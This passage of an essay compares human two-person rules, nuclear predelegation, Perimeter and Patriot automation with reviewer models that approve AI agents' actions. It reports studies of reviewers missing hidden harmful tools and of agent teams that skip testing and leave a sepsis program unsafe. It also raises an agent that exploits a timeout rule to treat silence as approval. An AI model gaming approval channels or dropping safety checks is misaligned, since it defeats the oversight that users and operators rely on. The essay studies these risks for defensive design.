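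They tested this on 682 tasks in which carrying out the request naively would do harm. They also built 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, each paired with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. All systems used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, and both auto mode and Caper used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. The auto mode results therefore reflect Anthropic's design with another company's model.

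| System | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 hidden-tool tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Making a text-only reviewer stricter would not have closed the gap. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's own reviewer the full conversation but no report of effects, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and harm in the hidden-tool tasks was still 17.6%. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins and harm fell to 7.8%. A trial run added about half a second to each command that the reviewer allowed.

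A trial run can't safely send an email or make a payment, because restoring the files on one machine doesn't undo either. A program can also behave well during the trial and badly later. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the hidden-tool tasks, which suit its strengths. But Anthropic has taken a similar approach in places. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer.

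Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch harm hidden in a malicious software package, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can do damage. Limits on credentials, like those PocketOS lacked, work even when the reviewer is wrong.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

Experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that adding more agents to check each other often fails to make up for what one reviewer misses, for a reason close to the shirking that Sagan described among guards. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance them.

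A single agent leaned towards catching sepsis, while a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, leaned towards saving money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only one and five points for two weaker models.

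The transcripts suggest diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the fault when they did notice. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. They also note that users often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, since one that ignores its boundaries is overeager.

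Reviews did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review the work. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

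On a second task, a program that recommends news articles, the gaps were smaller, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

Auto mode's reviewer avoids part of this problem because it has one job and can block an action. But it judges each action separately, and a series of acceptable actions can still add up to a bad result. Unless somebody gives an agent responsibility for the whole, as in the sepsis experiment, that responsibility stays with the user.

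When Claude hands part of its work to a second agent, the reviewer watching that agent sees Claude's instructions where the user's would normally be, so everything looks authorised. Claude Code therefore has the reviewer check the instructions before the second agent starts. The reviewer checks again when the agent reports back, but if it finds a problem then, Claude still receives the report with a warning attached.

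### When a person should hold the second key

The two-person rule transfers only partly to AI agents. One part that works well is a separate check that the agent can't talk its way past, and a reviewer model does this better than a person who has to approve every command. The model loses nothing by refusing, whereas Major Hering lost his career for asking a question. But having a person and a reviewer model judge the same text hundreds of times a day is a poor version of the two-person rule. A person is worth adding when requests are rare, the stakes are high, and the person has information that the reviewer lacks.

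Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March it wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. Manual mode is also the default for organisations that use its settings for US health-privacy law.

The arithmetic supports the recommendation. Suppose one in 50 changes to a live database is wrongful, the AI reviewer misses 17% of those, and an attentive person catches half of what it misses. If a wrongful change costs $20,000, the person's review is worth $34 per change. At $60 an hour, that pays for about half an hour, which is enough time to look up what the database is for and who uses it. The one-half figure is a guess, and the testers caught only 5% of what the reviewer missed. To catch half, the person would need to see few requests and check the database's own records.

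Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, a business software company, turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set his agent not to message other people without him. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code himself before they go out.

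Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, so we can't use their accounts to judge how often things go wrong. But they all still require a second approval for actions that are hard to undo or that affect somebody else. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a similar system, with a small model that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

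A person can do this only while awake and within reach. Zhou once started an agent at ten in the evening, and it worked until five in the morning. For a run like that, he has to decide before going to bed which actions the agent may take without him and which must wait for him.

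## Predelegation of nuclear use: Eisenhower's instructions, letters of last resort and Perimeter

In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower faced the same kind of decision about nuclear weapons. A Soviet attack might kill him or cut him off from his forces before he could order a response, so he authorized a few senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. He kept the arrangement so secret that the US government released no documents confirming it until the 1990s.

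The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates Eisenhower's first instructions to late 1956, when he let air defence forces use nuclear weapons to stop bombers attacking US territory. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation, but officials took until late 1959 to turn it into orders for individual commanders. Wellerstein's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (2020) summarises a February 1957 draft that already contained the main limits. Under that draft, commanders could not use nuclear weapons against a minor attack, could use no more than they needed, and had to report to the president at once.

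Eisenhower worked on the wording himself. He thought that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). He had a senior Pentagon official meet the commanders to make sure they all interpreted the instructions the same way. Only six or seven of them would see the text, and each had to certify that he had shown it to nobody else.

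### Who could fire, and on what conditions

The main holders of predelegated authority were the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven three- or four-star commanders held it in the years between Eisenhower and Gerald Ford. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States if nobody could reach the president or a successor (National Security Archive, 2001).

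The Office of the Historian has published parts of the order to Strategic Air Command in *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. Each commander had to ensure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he held it only until he could reach the president or someone empowered to act on the president's behalf.

In March 1964, Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version of the instructions, which he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarised it for him that September in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, which listed four situations.

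| Situation | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | What he could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US by air or through space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air |
| Missile attack on the US from the sea, about to begin | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets at sea |
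| Nuclear attack on the US that calls for retaliation | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Burr points out that Eisenhower's version of the rule on forces abroad applied even if the enemy had not used nuclear weapons. If Soviet tanks had overrun the US army in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war there on his own authority.

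In all four situations, a commander who lost contact with Washington also needed evidence of an attack before he had authority to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower insisted that a commander who retaliated must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred. The need for evidence mattered because contact failed so often. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who studied nuclear command in the Pacific, wrote in a memoir that the headquarters in Hawaii lost touch with Washington for part of every day. Ships and bases further west regularly lost touch with Hawaii too, so Admiral Harry Felt, who ran Pacific Command, passed his authority down to the next level of officers. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower had said in December 1958 that nobody should do this without his specific approval. If Ellsberg was right, officers whom Eisenhower had never approved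 were out of contact every day, and the only remaining safeguard was their judgement about whether a major attack had begun.

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, worried about that judgement. In January 1963 he told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest". He had good reason to worry, since the Air Force had test-fired a long-range missile during the Cuban missile crisis three months earlier. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

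John F. Kennedy had also kept Eisenhower's advance authorisations. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes how Eisenhower and an aide showed Kennedy the book containing them the day before his inauguration. Bundy warned Kennedy the same month that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

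Voters did not know about this arrangement. When Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, raised the subject in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson replied that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy thought this was inaccurate and advised him to admit that instructions existed for some emergencies, but Johnson never corrected the statement. The arrangement therefore weakened civilian control, because a general might make the decision and the public could not object to a policy that the president denied having.

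### The 1968 revision

By then the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. On 14 October 1968 Johnson's advisers asked him to change them. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record three proposals:

- The old orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack. The new ones would direct the response at one country, and allow a limited response if the attack was small or accidental.
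- Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The existing plan called for nuclear ones.
- Commanders would receive two documents instead of one.

Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the revision the next day. The second document turned out to be a list of US nuclear agreements with foreign governments.

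Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, suggests how China came to be on the list. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, the U.S. nuclear war plan created in 1960, called for one massive attack on all Soviet bloc targets, including China. A later version let the president spare particular countries, but the standing instructions apparently never included that option. A general acting for a dead president would then have had fewer choices than the president, and might have destroyed China in response to a Soviet attack.

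The notes are hard to reconcile with Bundy's 1964 summary, which names only the Soviet Union as a target and rules out strikes on its territory after an attack on US forces abroad. The notes are brief, and most of the 1964 text is still secret. But both sets of advisers understood that they were dealing with orders written years earlier. Since then, the Soviet Union had gained the ability to answer a full attack with one of its own, which made a full response to a small or accidental attack far more dangerous for Americans too.

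### What is known today

Nobody outside the government knows whether any such instructions still exist. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the United States planned to withdraw at least some of them in 1976, while research by Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, indicates that they continued into the late 1980s. Blair later wrote that President Clinton and his defense secretary quietly cut back predelegation around 1993. A State Department advisory board wrote in 2016 that there was no predelegation, but added that arrangements for when nobody can reach the leadership "might be an exception". Eisenhower wrote much of his policy for that case, so instructions like his could still exist despite the board's denial.

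The alternative to predelegation is to make sure that someone with a legal claim to the presidency survives. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2017 email in which the command bases the authority to release nuclear weapons on the laws of presidential succession. The email leaves open whether standing instructions also exist.

### The case for giving authority in advance

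Feaver and Geers start from the danger that an enemy could disarm the country by killing the president or cutting his communications. Standing instructions would still work in either case.

They also compare predelegation with the other ways of replacing a dead president. By law, the office passes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet. In a nuclear war, many of these people might be dead or out of contact, and few would know the war plans. Passing command down the military ranks would be faster but legally doubtful, and it could produce several "presidents" at once as communications failed and returned. Predelegation avoids these problems because the president makes the decision while alive, and the commander only carries it out.

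A White House meeting in March 1964 supports their doubts about succession. According to Burr, notes of the briefing described power passing from the president to the vice president and then to McNamara. But the country had been without a vice president since Johnson succeeded Kennedy, and by law the Speaker was next in line. The president's advisers had the order of succession wrong, even in peacetime and with him in the room.

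Predelegation has two further advantages, according to Feaver and Geers. A president can draw the authority as narrowly as he likes and take it back once communications return. It is also "essentially free" compared with building a communications network that could survive any attack. But for years the government seems not to have written its instructions narrowly, though it could have. And while predelegation does save money, it raises the risk of a wrongful launch.

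### The case against

The strongest objection to predelegation is that a commander who can give a proper order alone can also make an improper one look genuine. His subordinates check whether an order is authentic, so his order will pass that check even if he has misread the situation or disagrees with the president.

Military commanders and civilian leaders could disagree about when to use nuclear weapons. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the long-time head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy the planes before they took off. No released part of the instructions Eisenhower later approved would have allowed this. Feaver and Geers add that officers may feel pressure to use their weapons before they lose them, whereas a civilian might accept the loss of a base to keep a war from spreading.

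The conditions for predelegated use are also hard to write. Narrow instructions may not fit the crisis that happens, while loose ones leave the commander to decide for himself when to use nuclear weapons. Governments must also decide how much to disclose. An enemy that knows about predelegation has less reason to attack the capital, but one that knows the details can look for ways around them. The United States kept even the existence of predelegation secret, which, as Ellsberg complained, gave up much of the benefit.

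Finally, the authority is hard to take back. In principle it lapses once the president can be reached again, but by then the commander may have acted. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* tells him to warn crewed retaliatory forces that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets, but a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

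### Why a lock at the top rules it out

A general with predelegated authority to fire a nuclear weapon still cannot fire it if only the president's staff have the code to its permissive action link, because he would need the code when nobody in Washington could send it.

The government can solve this by giving the general the code beforehand. The lock still stops a thief, a pilot or a junior officer, but no longer stops the general. If seven commanders hold codes, seven more people can give a wrongful launch order. Splitting each code between two commanders would help guard against a single rogue commander, but the two would have to reach each other during an attack that had already cut off the president.

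People can also keep codes after losing the authority that justified them. Blair wrote that when the Clinton administration cut back predelegation, it did not take back the codes the military already held. The token at PocketOS was a similar leftover. A company can tell an agent that it no longer has permission, but the agent can still use its credential until somebody revokes it.

### Why it was easier to justify for defence

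Eisenhower gave his commanders the most freedom with defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles for shooting down bombers. These are useful for only a few minutes, so even a short wait for permission can amount to a refusal. A mistake also does less harm, because the weapon explodes high in the air or out at sea, and an enemy whose cities are untouched has less reason to escalate. In the earlier formula, a false block is more harmful and a wrongful action less harmful, which justifies firing on weaker evidence. Bundy reported Eisenhower's belief that when only military forces would suffer, the decision was "a very much less serious matter".

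Using nuclear weapons for air defence would still have endangered people below, since the weapons would have exploded largely over the United States and Canada. Other plans put allied territory at risk. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that if allies learned of the instructions, they would try to restrict the weapons or expel US forces. Armies later gave air-defence machines, including the Patriot missile system, the authority to fire.

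### The British letters

Britain handles its missile submarines differently. The head of the armed forces tells each new prime minister what a Trident missile would do, and the prime minister then writes the same letter by hand to each of the four submarine captains. The letter is kept in a safe on board and contains instructions to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government. When the prime minister leaves office, the navy destroys the letters unopened.

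The American Prospect's *Human Button* (2008), a commentary on a BBC radio documentary, lists four possible orders:

- retaliate
- do not retaliate
- use your own judgement
- place the submarine under Australian or American command

The captain decides whether to fire only if the letter tells him to use his own judgement. If it orders retaliation, he has to decide only whether the state has fallen. It can also order him not to retaliate, so opening it does not commit anyone to a launch. Ministers' later statements suggest that either order is possible. James Callaghan, a former prime minister, indicated that he would have retaliated even if Britain had already been destroyed. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said he would have found it "very, very difficult indeed" to agree to using the weapon, as Forces News reports.

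The captain has to work out for himself whether the state has fallen, because asking by radio could reveal his position. In 1983, according to the encyclopedia article *Letters of last resort*, a captain was to open a letter from the fleet's commander-in-chief if Britain had evidently suffered a nuclear attack, or if naval communications had been silent for four hours. Captains now reportedly make a longer series of checks. According to an account quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2007), one of the last is whether the *Today* programme on BBC Radio 4 has been off the air for several days.

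That detail has become famous, but there is little evidence for it. The Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom* explains that the government kept every part of the current arrangements classified until December 2008, a year after the Arms Control Wonk post, when it released some procedures for the BBC documentary. Forces News also repeats a report that submarines went on alert in 2004 when Radio 4 went silent for about 15 minutes. If that happened, the crews reacted to a far shorter silence than the one in the test, though going on alert is a much smaller step than opening the safe.

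Feaver and Geers see the letters as an answer to the problem of secrecy. An enemy knows the letters exist, so it knows that killing the prime minister may not prevent retaliation, but it cannot know their contents. The letters have the same weakness as Eisenhower's instructions, because the prime minister wrote them before the crisis without knowing who would attack or why.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, for the same emergency. By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could kill them within minutes.

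The best-documented part of Perimeter is a rocket that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. It flies over the country and broadcasts launch orders to the missile forces below, so the orders can reach them even if the ground links are gone. Engineers tested it from 1979, and it entered service in January 1985. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still operational.

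Accounts conflict about what makes the rocket take off. Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop the system, described the following sequence to *Wired* magazine:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it lies nearly dormant.
2. It monitors seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If it detects one, it checks its links to the General Staff. If they still work and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour pass with no further sign of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that somebody is alive to give orders.
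4. If the links are dead, it passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

On this account, people make the final decision. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, describes three duty officers who would decide whether to launch the command rockets. He says that Soviet planners also drew up a version with no human in it but rejected it as crazy.

In the early 1990s, former Soviet officials contradicted one another about whether Perimeter was automatic. General Varfolomey Korobushin described a system that, once activated in a crisis, would launch everything automatically. General Andrian Danilevich said that the leadership had considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missile design, agreed that it was never built and said that a marshal had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Vitaly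 Katayev, a party official, said that it was working by the early 1980s but that somebody had to switch it on. Blair described an automatic system in 1993 but by 2007 was calling it "semi-automatic". Most later accounts include a human decision, but no outsider has inspected the sensors or the rules that link them to the bunker.

Blair said in 1993 that many Russian missiles could fire automatically once they received the broadcast. If so, the officers in the bunker are the last people who can refuse to launch them, whereas an American order still has to pass through launch crews.

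Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who sees a doubtful warning and believes he must fire now or lose the chance may fire at a false alarm. With Perimeter, he can switch the system on and wait, because retaliation will follow even if he dies. The argument is plausible, and it implies that delegating authority to subordinates can reduce the pressure on a leader to act quickly. But the leader has to trust the system, and Perimeter transfers the risk of error to a few officers who would have minutes to interpret a sensor reading and a dead telephone line.

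### What to do when nobody answers

All these arrangements have to settle what a delegate should do when it hears nothing from its principal. As far as published accounts show, silence alone is not sufficient reason to fire under any of them.

| | Eisenhower's instructions | British letters | Perimeter (Yarynich's account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A senior commander | A submarine captain | Duty officers in a bunker |
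| Evidence besides silence | An attack that the commander knows to be real | Other checks that the state has fallen | An earlier order to switch on, and signs of a nuclear explosion |
| What the delegate receives | Permission to fire | Usually an order, which may be not to fire | Permission to fire |

Radio silence is weak evidence of an attack because it usually has an ordinary cause. Suppose a nuclear attack on Britain happens once in 10,000 years and would certainly take Radio 4 off the air, and that ordinary faults do so once in ten years. Over 10,000 years, faults would cause about 1,000 silences and an attack would cause one, so the chance that any given silence means war is about 0.1%. Suppose the captain also has a second check, such as naval communications, which an attack would also silence but which fails during only 1% of the radio faults. If both are silent, the chance of an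 attack rises to about 9%. If a third check of the same quality is silent too, it rises to about 91%. These rates are invented, but they show why a captain needs several signs. The second check adds little, though, if one power cut can silence both the BBC and the navy's transmitter.

A delegate that can safely wait can collect more evidence. A submarine hidden in the ocean loses little by listening for several days, but a bomber commander under attack might have lost his aircraft within the hour. Making the delegate hard to destroy helps with "never" as well as "always", because it removes the reason to hurry.

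When waiting is harmless, the default should be to stop. Trains have a dead man's switch that stops them if the driver lets go, since a stationary train is usually safe. Similarly, if the agent cleaning up a company's servers overnight asks at three in the morning whether it may delete a volume and gets no reply, everyone is probably asleep. Their silence isn't evidence of whether they would agree, and the deletion can wait until nine. If the disk under the live database will fill up within the hour, waiting does damage too, but the agent can move some old logs to other storage, which somebody can reverse in the morning.

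An AI agent can influence whether it gets an answer more than a submarine captain can. Suppose the company lets its agent go ahead if nobody replies within ten minutes. Sending a question to an unread inbox then has the same effect as getting approval, and an agent that tries different ways to finish its task may discover this. Eisenhower's commanders also judged for themselves whether they had made "every effort" to reach him, but he could choose them and brief them personally. For an agent, the surrounding software should choose the channel, confirm that the message arrived and time the wait.

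### From nuclear weapons to cyber defence

In 2017, Feaver and Geers asked whether governments should predelegate authority to respond to cyberattacks. They saw three similarities to nuclear war: attacks come fast, attacks come by surprise, and only specialists understand the weapons.

The case for delegating authority in advance is stronger for cyberattacks than for missiles, because malicious code can do its damage before any human has looked at the evidence, while a nuclear commander would probably have had a few minutes to think. Feaver and Geers conclude that some authority will have to go to automated systems, and that this should be easy to grant if the systems only defend. Counterattacks were different because breaking into a well-protected network took months of skilled human work, which left time to ask permission. That reasoning is weaker if software can prepare a counterattack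 in minutes.

The conditions for using predelegated authority are harder to write when attacks are hard to predict. Antivirus companies were already collecting more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, so no list of approved responses could cover each one. Feaver and Geers therefore expect instructions for cyber defence to be looser than Eisenhower's.

The difficulty of attribution, or working out who is responsible, holds them back. A ballistic missile "has a return address", as they put it, whereas most investigations of cyberattacks end at a hacked computer whose owner knows nothing about the attack. In 2008 malicious code spread through US military networks from a flash drive plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. Officials suspected a foreign intelligence service but could not establish which. The Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide, a defence that, unlike retaliation,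 did not depend on knowing who was behind the attack.

The stakes of a cyberattack are also lower, since victims can often reverse its effects. Leaders who predelegated nuclear use accepted a serious risk to guard against national destruction, and Feaver and Geers doubt that political leaders would take comparable risks to guard against a lesser threat.

They end up with graduated authority. Defenders may always block or discard hostile traffic, even if they don't know who sent it. If that fails and the harm would be grave, they might end the malicious process on the attacking machine and leave its other work running. Shutting down the whole machine comes last, because it might also be running part of another country's public health system. Serious retaliation would need a confirmed culprit.

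Even the mildest step can go wrong if it is automatic. Feaver and Geers warn that attackers can disguise where an attack comes from. An attacker who knows that a hospital's network blocks any address that sends hostile traffic could forge such traffic to look as if it came from the hospital's own laboratory, and the defence would then cut off the test results.

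## Patriot missiles in 2003: firing authority given to a machine

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's automated Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Eisenhower had let a few commanders fire without a further order under conditions he set in advance. The Army gave software a similar authority in Patriot's automatic mode.

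### Why the Army wanted an automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its software tracks what the radar detects and classifies each object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the contractor adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once somebody gave Safeguard the go-ahead, its computer ran most of the battle. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

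That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot crews had to stop Iraqi Scud missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to control each one, and several missiles at once can overwhelm an operator. Failing to intercept one can also be deadly. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A software timing error had made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran.

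In the earlier formula, a false block now means letting a missile through, and a wrongful action means shooting at a friendly aircraft. If the first kills 28 people, as at Dhahran, and the second kills two, firing makes sense unless the chance that the target is friendly exceeds 28/30, or 93%. Dhahran was an extreme case, but even if a missile that gets through kills only two people on average, the threshold is still 50%, and a crew that waits to be more certain may miss its chance to fire.

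The share of warnings that are false depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying relative to the number of real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 coalition flights in Iraq and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong. With 900 real missiles, less than 0.5% of its warnings would have been wrong. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to Iraq.

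Patriot did well on the "always" side. It engaged all nine missiles, and the Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

### The Tornado

The British inquiry's findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Late on 22 March 2003 (02:48 the next morning in Kuwait), the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards its base. The battery's response went as follows:

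1. The software compared the aircraft's flight path with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them.
2. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. It received no reply.
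3. The crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The aircrew could use the procedures for flying without IFF only if they knew it was broken. A second, unencrypted form of IFF might have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's equipment. The battery's crew had no wider picture of the aircraft around them, and they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

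If the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had paid little attention to teaching them to recognise false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

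*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) points out that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator approved the shot. Scharre counts three independent failures, in the software's classification, the IFF and the human operator, but they were partly linked. The missing IFF reply was one of the software's criteria for a hostile missile, and the operator relied on the software's classification. The British inquiry found that a reply from the encrypted IFF would have prevented both the classification and the shot. One faulty transponder therefore helped to make all three checks fail, much as one shared belief did at Minot.

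### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Ding includes this incident in his figure that friendly fire made up 25% of Patriot's 12 engagements. Without it, Patriot fired on two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18%, which better measures how often its own shots were wrong.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

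On 2 April, a Patriot system showed an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, meant only to prepare when he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

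There was no ballistic missile. Investigators blamed electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars operating close together could create "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The interceptor's own seeker apparently found a US Navy F/A-18 near where the missile should have been. The interceptor hit the jet and killed its pilot.

It is still unclear exactly why the interceptor homed in on the jet. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile, but in his 2017 account the jet was simply in the wrong place. Both accounts could be partly true if the F/A-18 was the aircraft that produced the ghost track.

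The crew saw a missile on their display, and Hawley doubts they knew they had hit an aircraft. He doesn't say how long the crew had to decide. An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias.

Standby was a poor safeguard because one setting controlled both whether a launcher was ready and whether it was allowed to fire. A permissive action link separates the two, so a crew can prepare a locked weapon without being able to use it. The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but requires an operator to consent to each engagement.

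The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, reacted to the second shootdown by forbidding them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon to get that approval, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. It made another friendly-fire shootdown less likely, but gave up much of the protection Patriot was there to provide. The new rule was never tested, because no more missiles arrived.

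### Operators who watched but did not judge

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who was responsible for Army air defence, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the team that tried to answer his question.

Hawley's explanation rests on the difference between making decisions and supervising a machine that makes them. Under supervisory control, the system does the work, and the operator monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. He argues that people are very bad at this. Few can concentrate for hours while nothing happens, and people stop checking after a long run of correct results. They also get less practice at the task itself, so they are slower to notice a fault and take over.

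Patriot's automatic mode made the operators' job harder because it gave them few ways to influence an engagement once it had begun. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The US government required "positive human control" of such systems, but he found that this could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened. Two accidents with several causes each can't show how much the crews' trust in the software contributed, and Hawley accepts that his field predicts the kinds of errors people will make much better than their number or timing. But later Patriot tests support him, because similar incidents still occurred, particularly when events departed from the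 script.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Ding doubts that better operators would have helped much, because they would still have had little time or information to overrule the software. He blames the development process, in which the Army and the contractor, Raytheon, left operators' feedback until the design was too expensive to change. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group ARI, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a system.

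Ding's argument fits the Tornado better, because an expert crew might have hesitated but would still have lacked the IFF codes and a wider picture of the airspace. Hawley's emphasis on expertise fits the F/A-18, because an officer who knew the system well would have realised that bringing the launchers to ready would fire them.

### The Navy's rules for Aegis

The US Navy had another way of preparing an automatic weapon for a particular situation. Its cruisers and destroyers use Aegis, a combat system that can automate everything from tracking a target to firing at it. The Navy calls the rules for these automatic responses "doctrine". A Navy specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes doctrine for ship combat systems in general as something people enter by hand to select and adjust automated reactions for the threats and surroundings they expect.

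Captains also write orders for their crews. *Battle Orders*, a Navy training presentation, advises captains to set engagement criteria and pre-planned responses, and to decide how much freedom the officer on watch has to release weapons. The Navy tests Aegis in simulations, at land sites and in live trials at sea, and tells the fleet about known limitations, according to its Naval Surface Warfare Center at Dahlgren.

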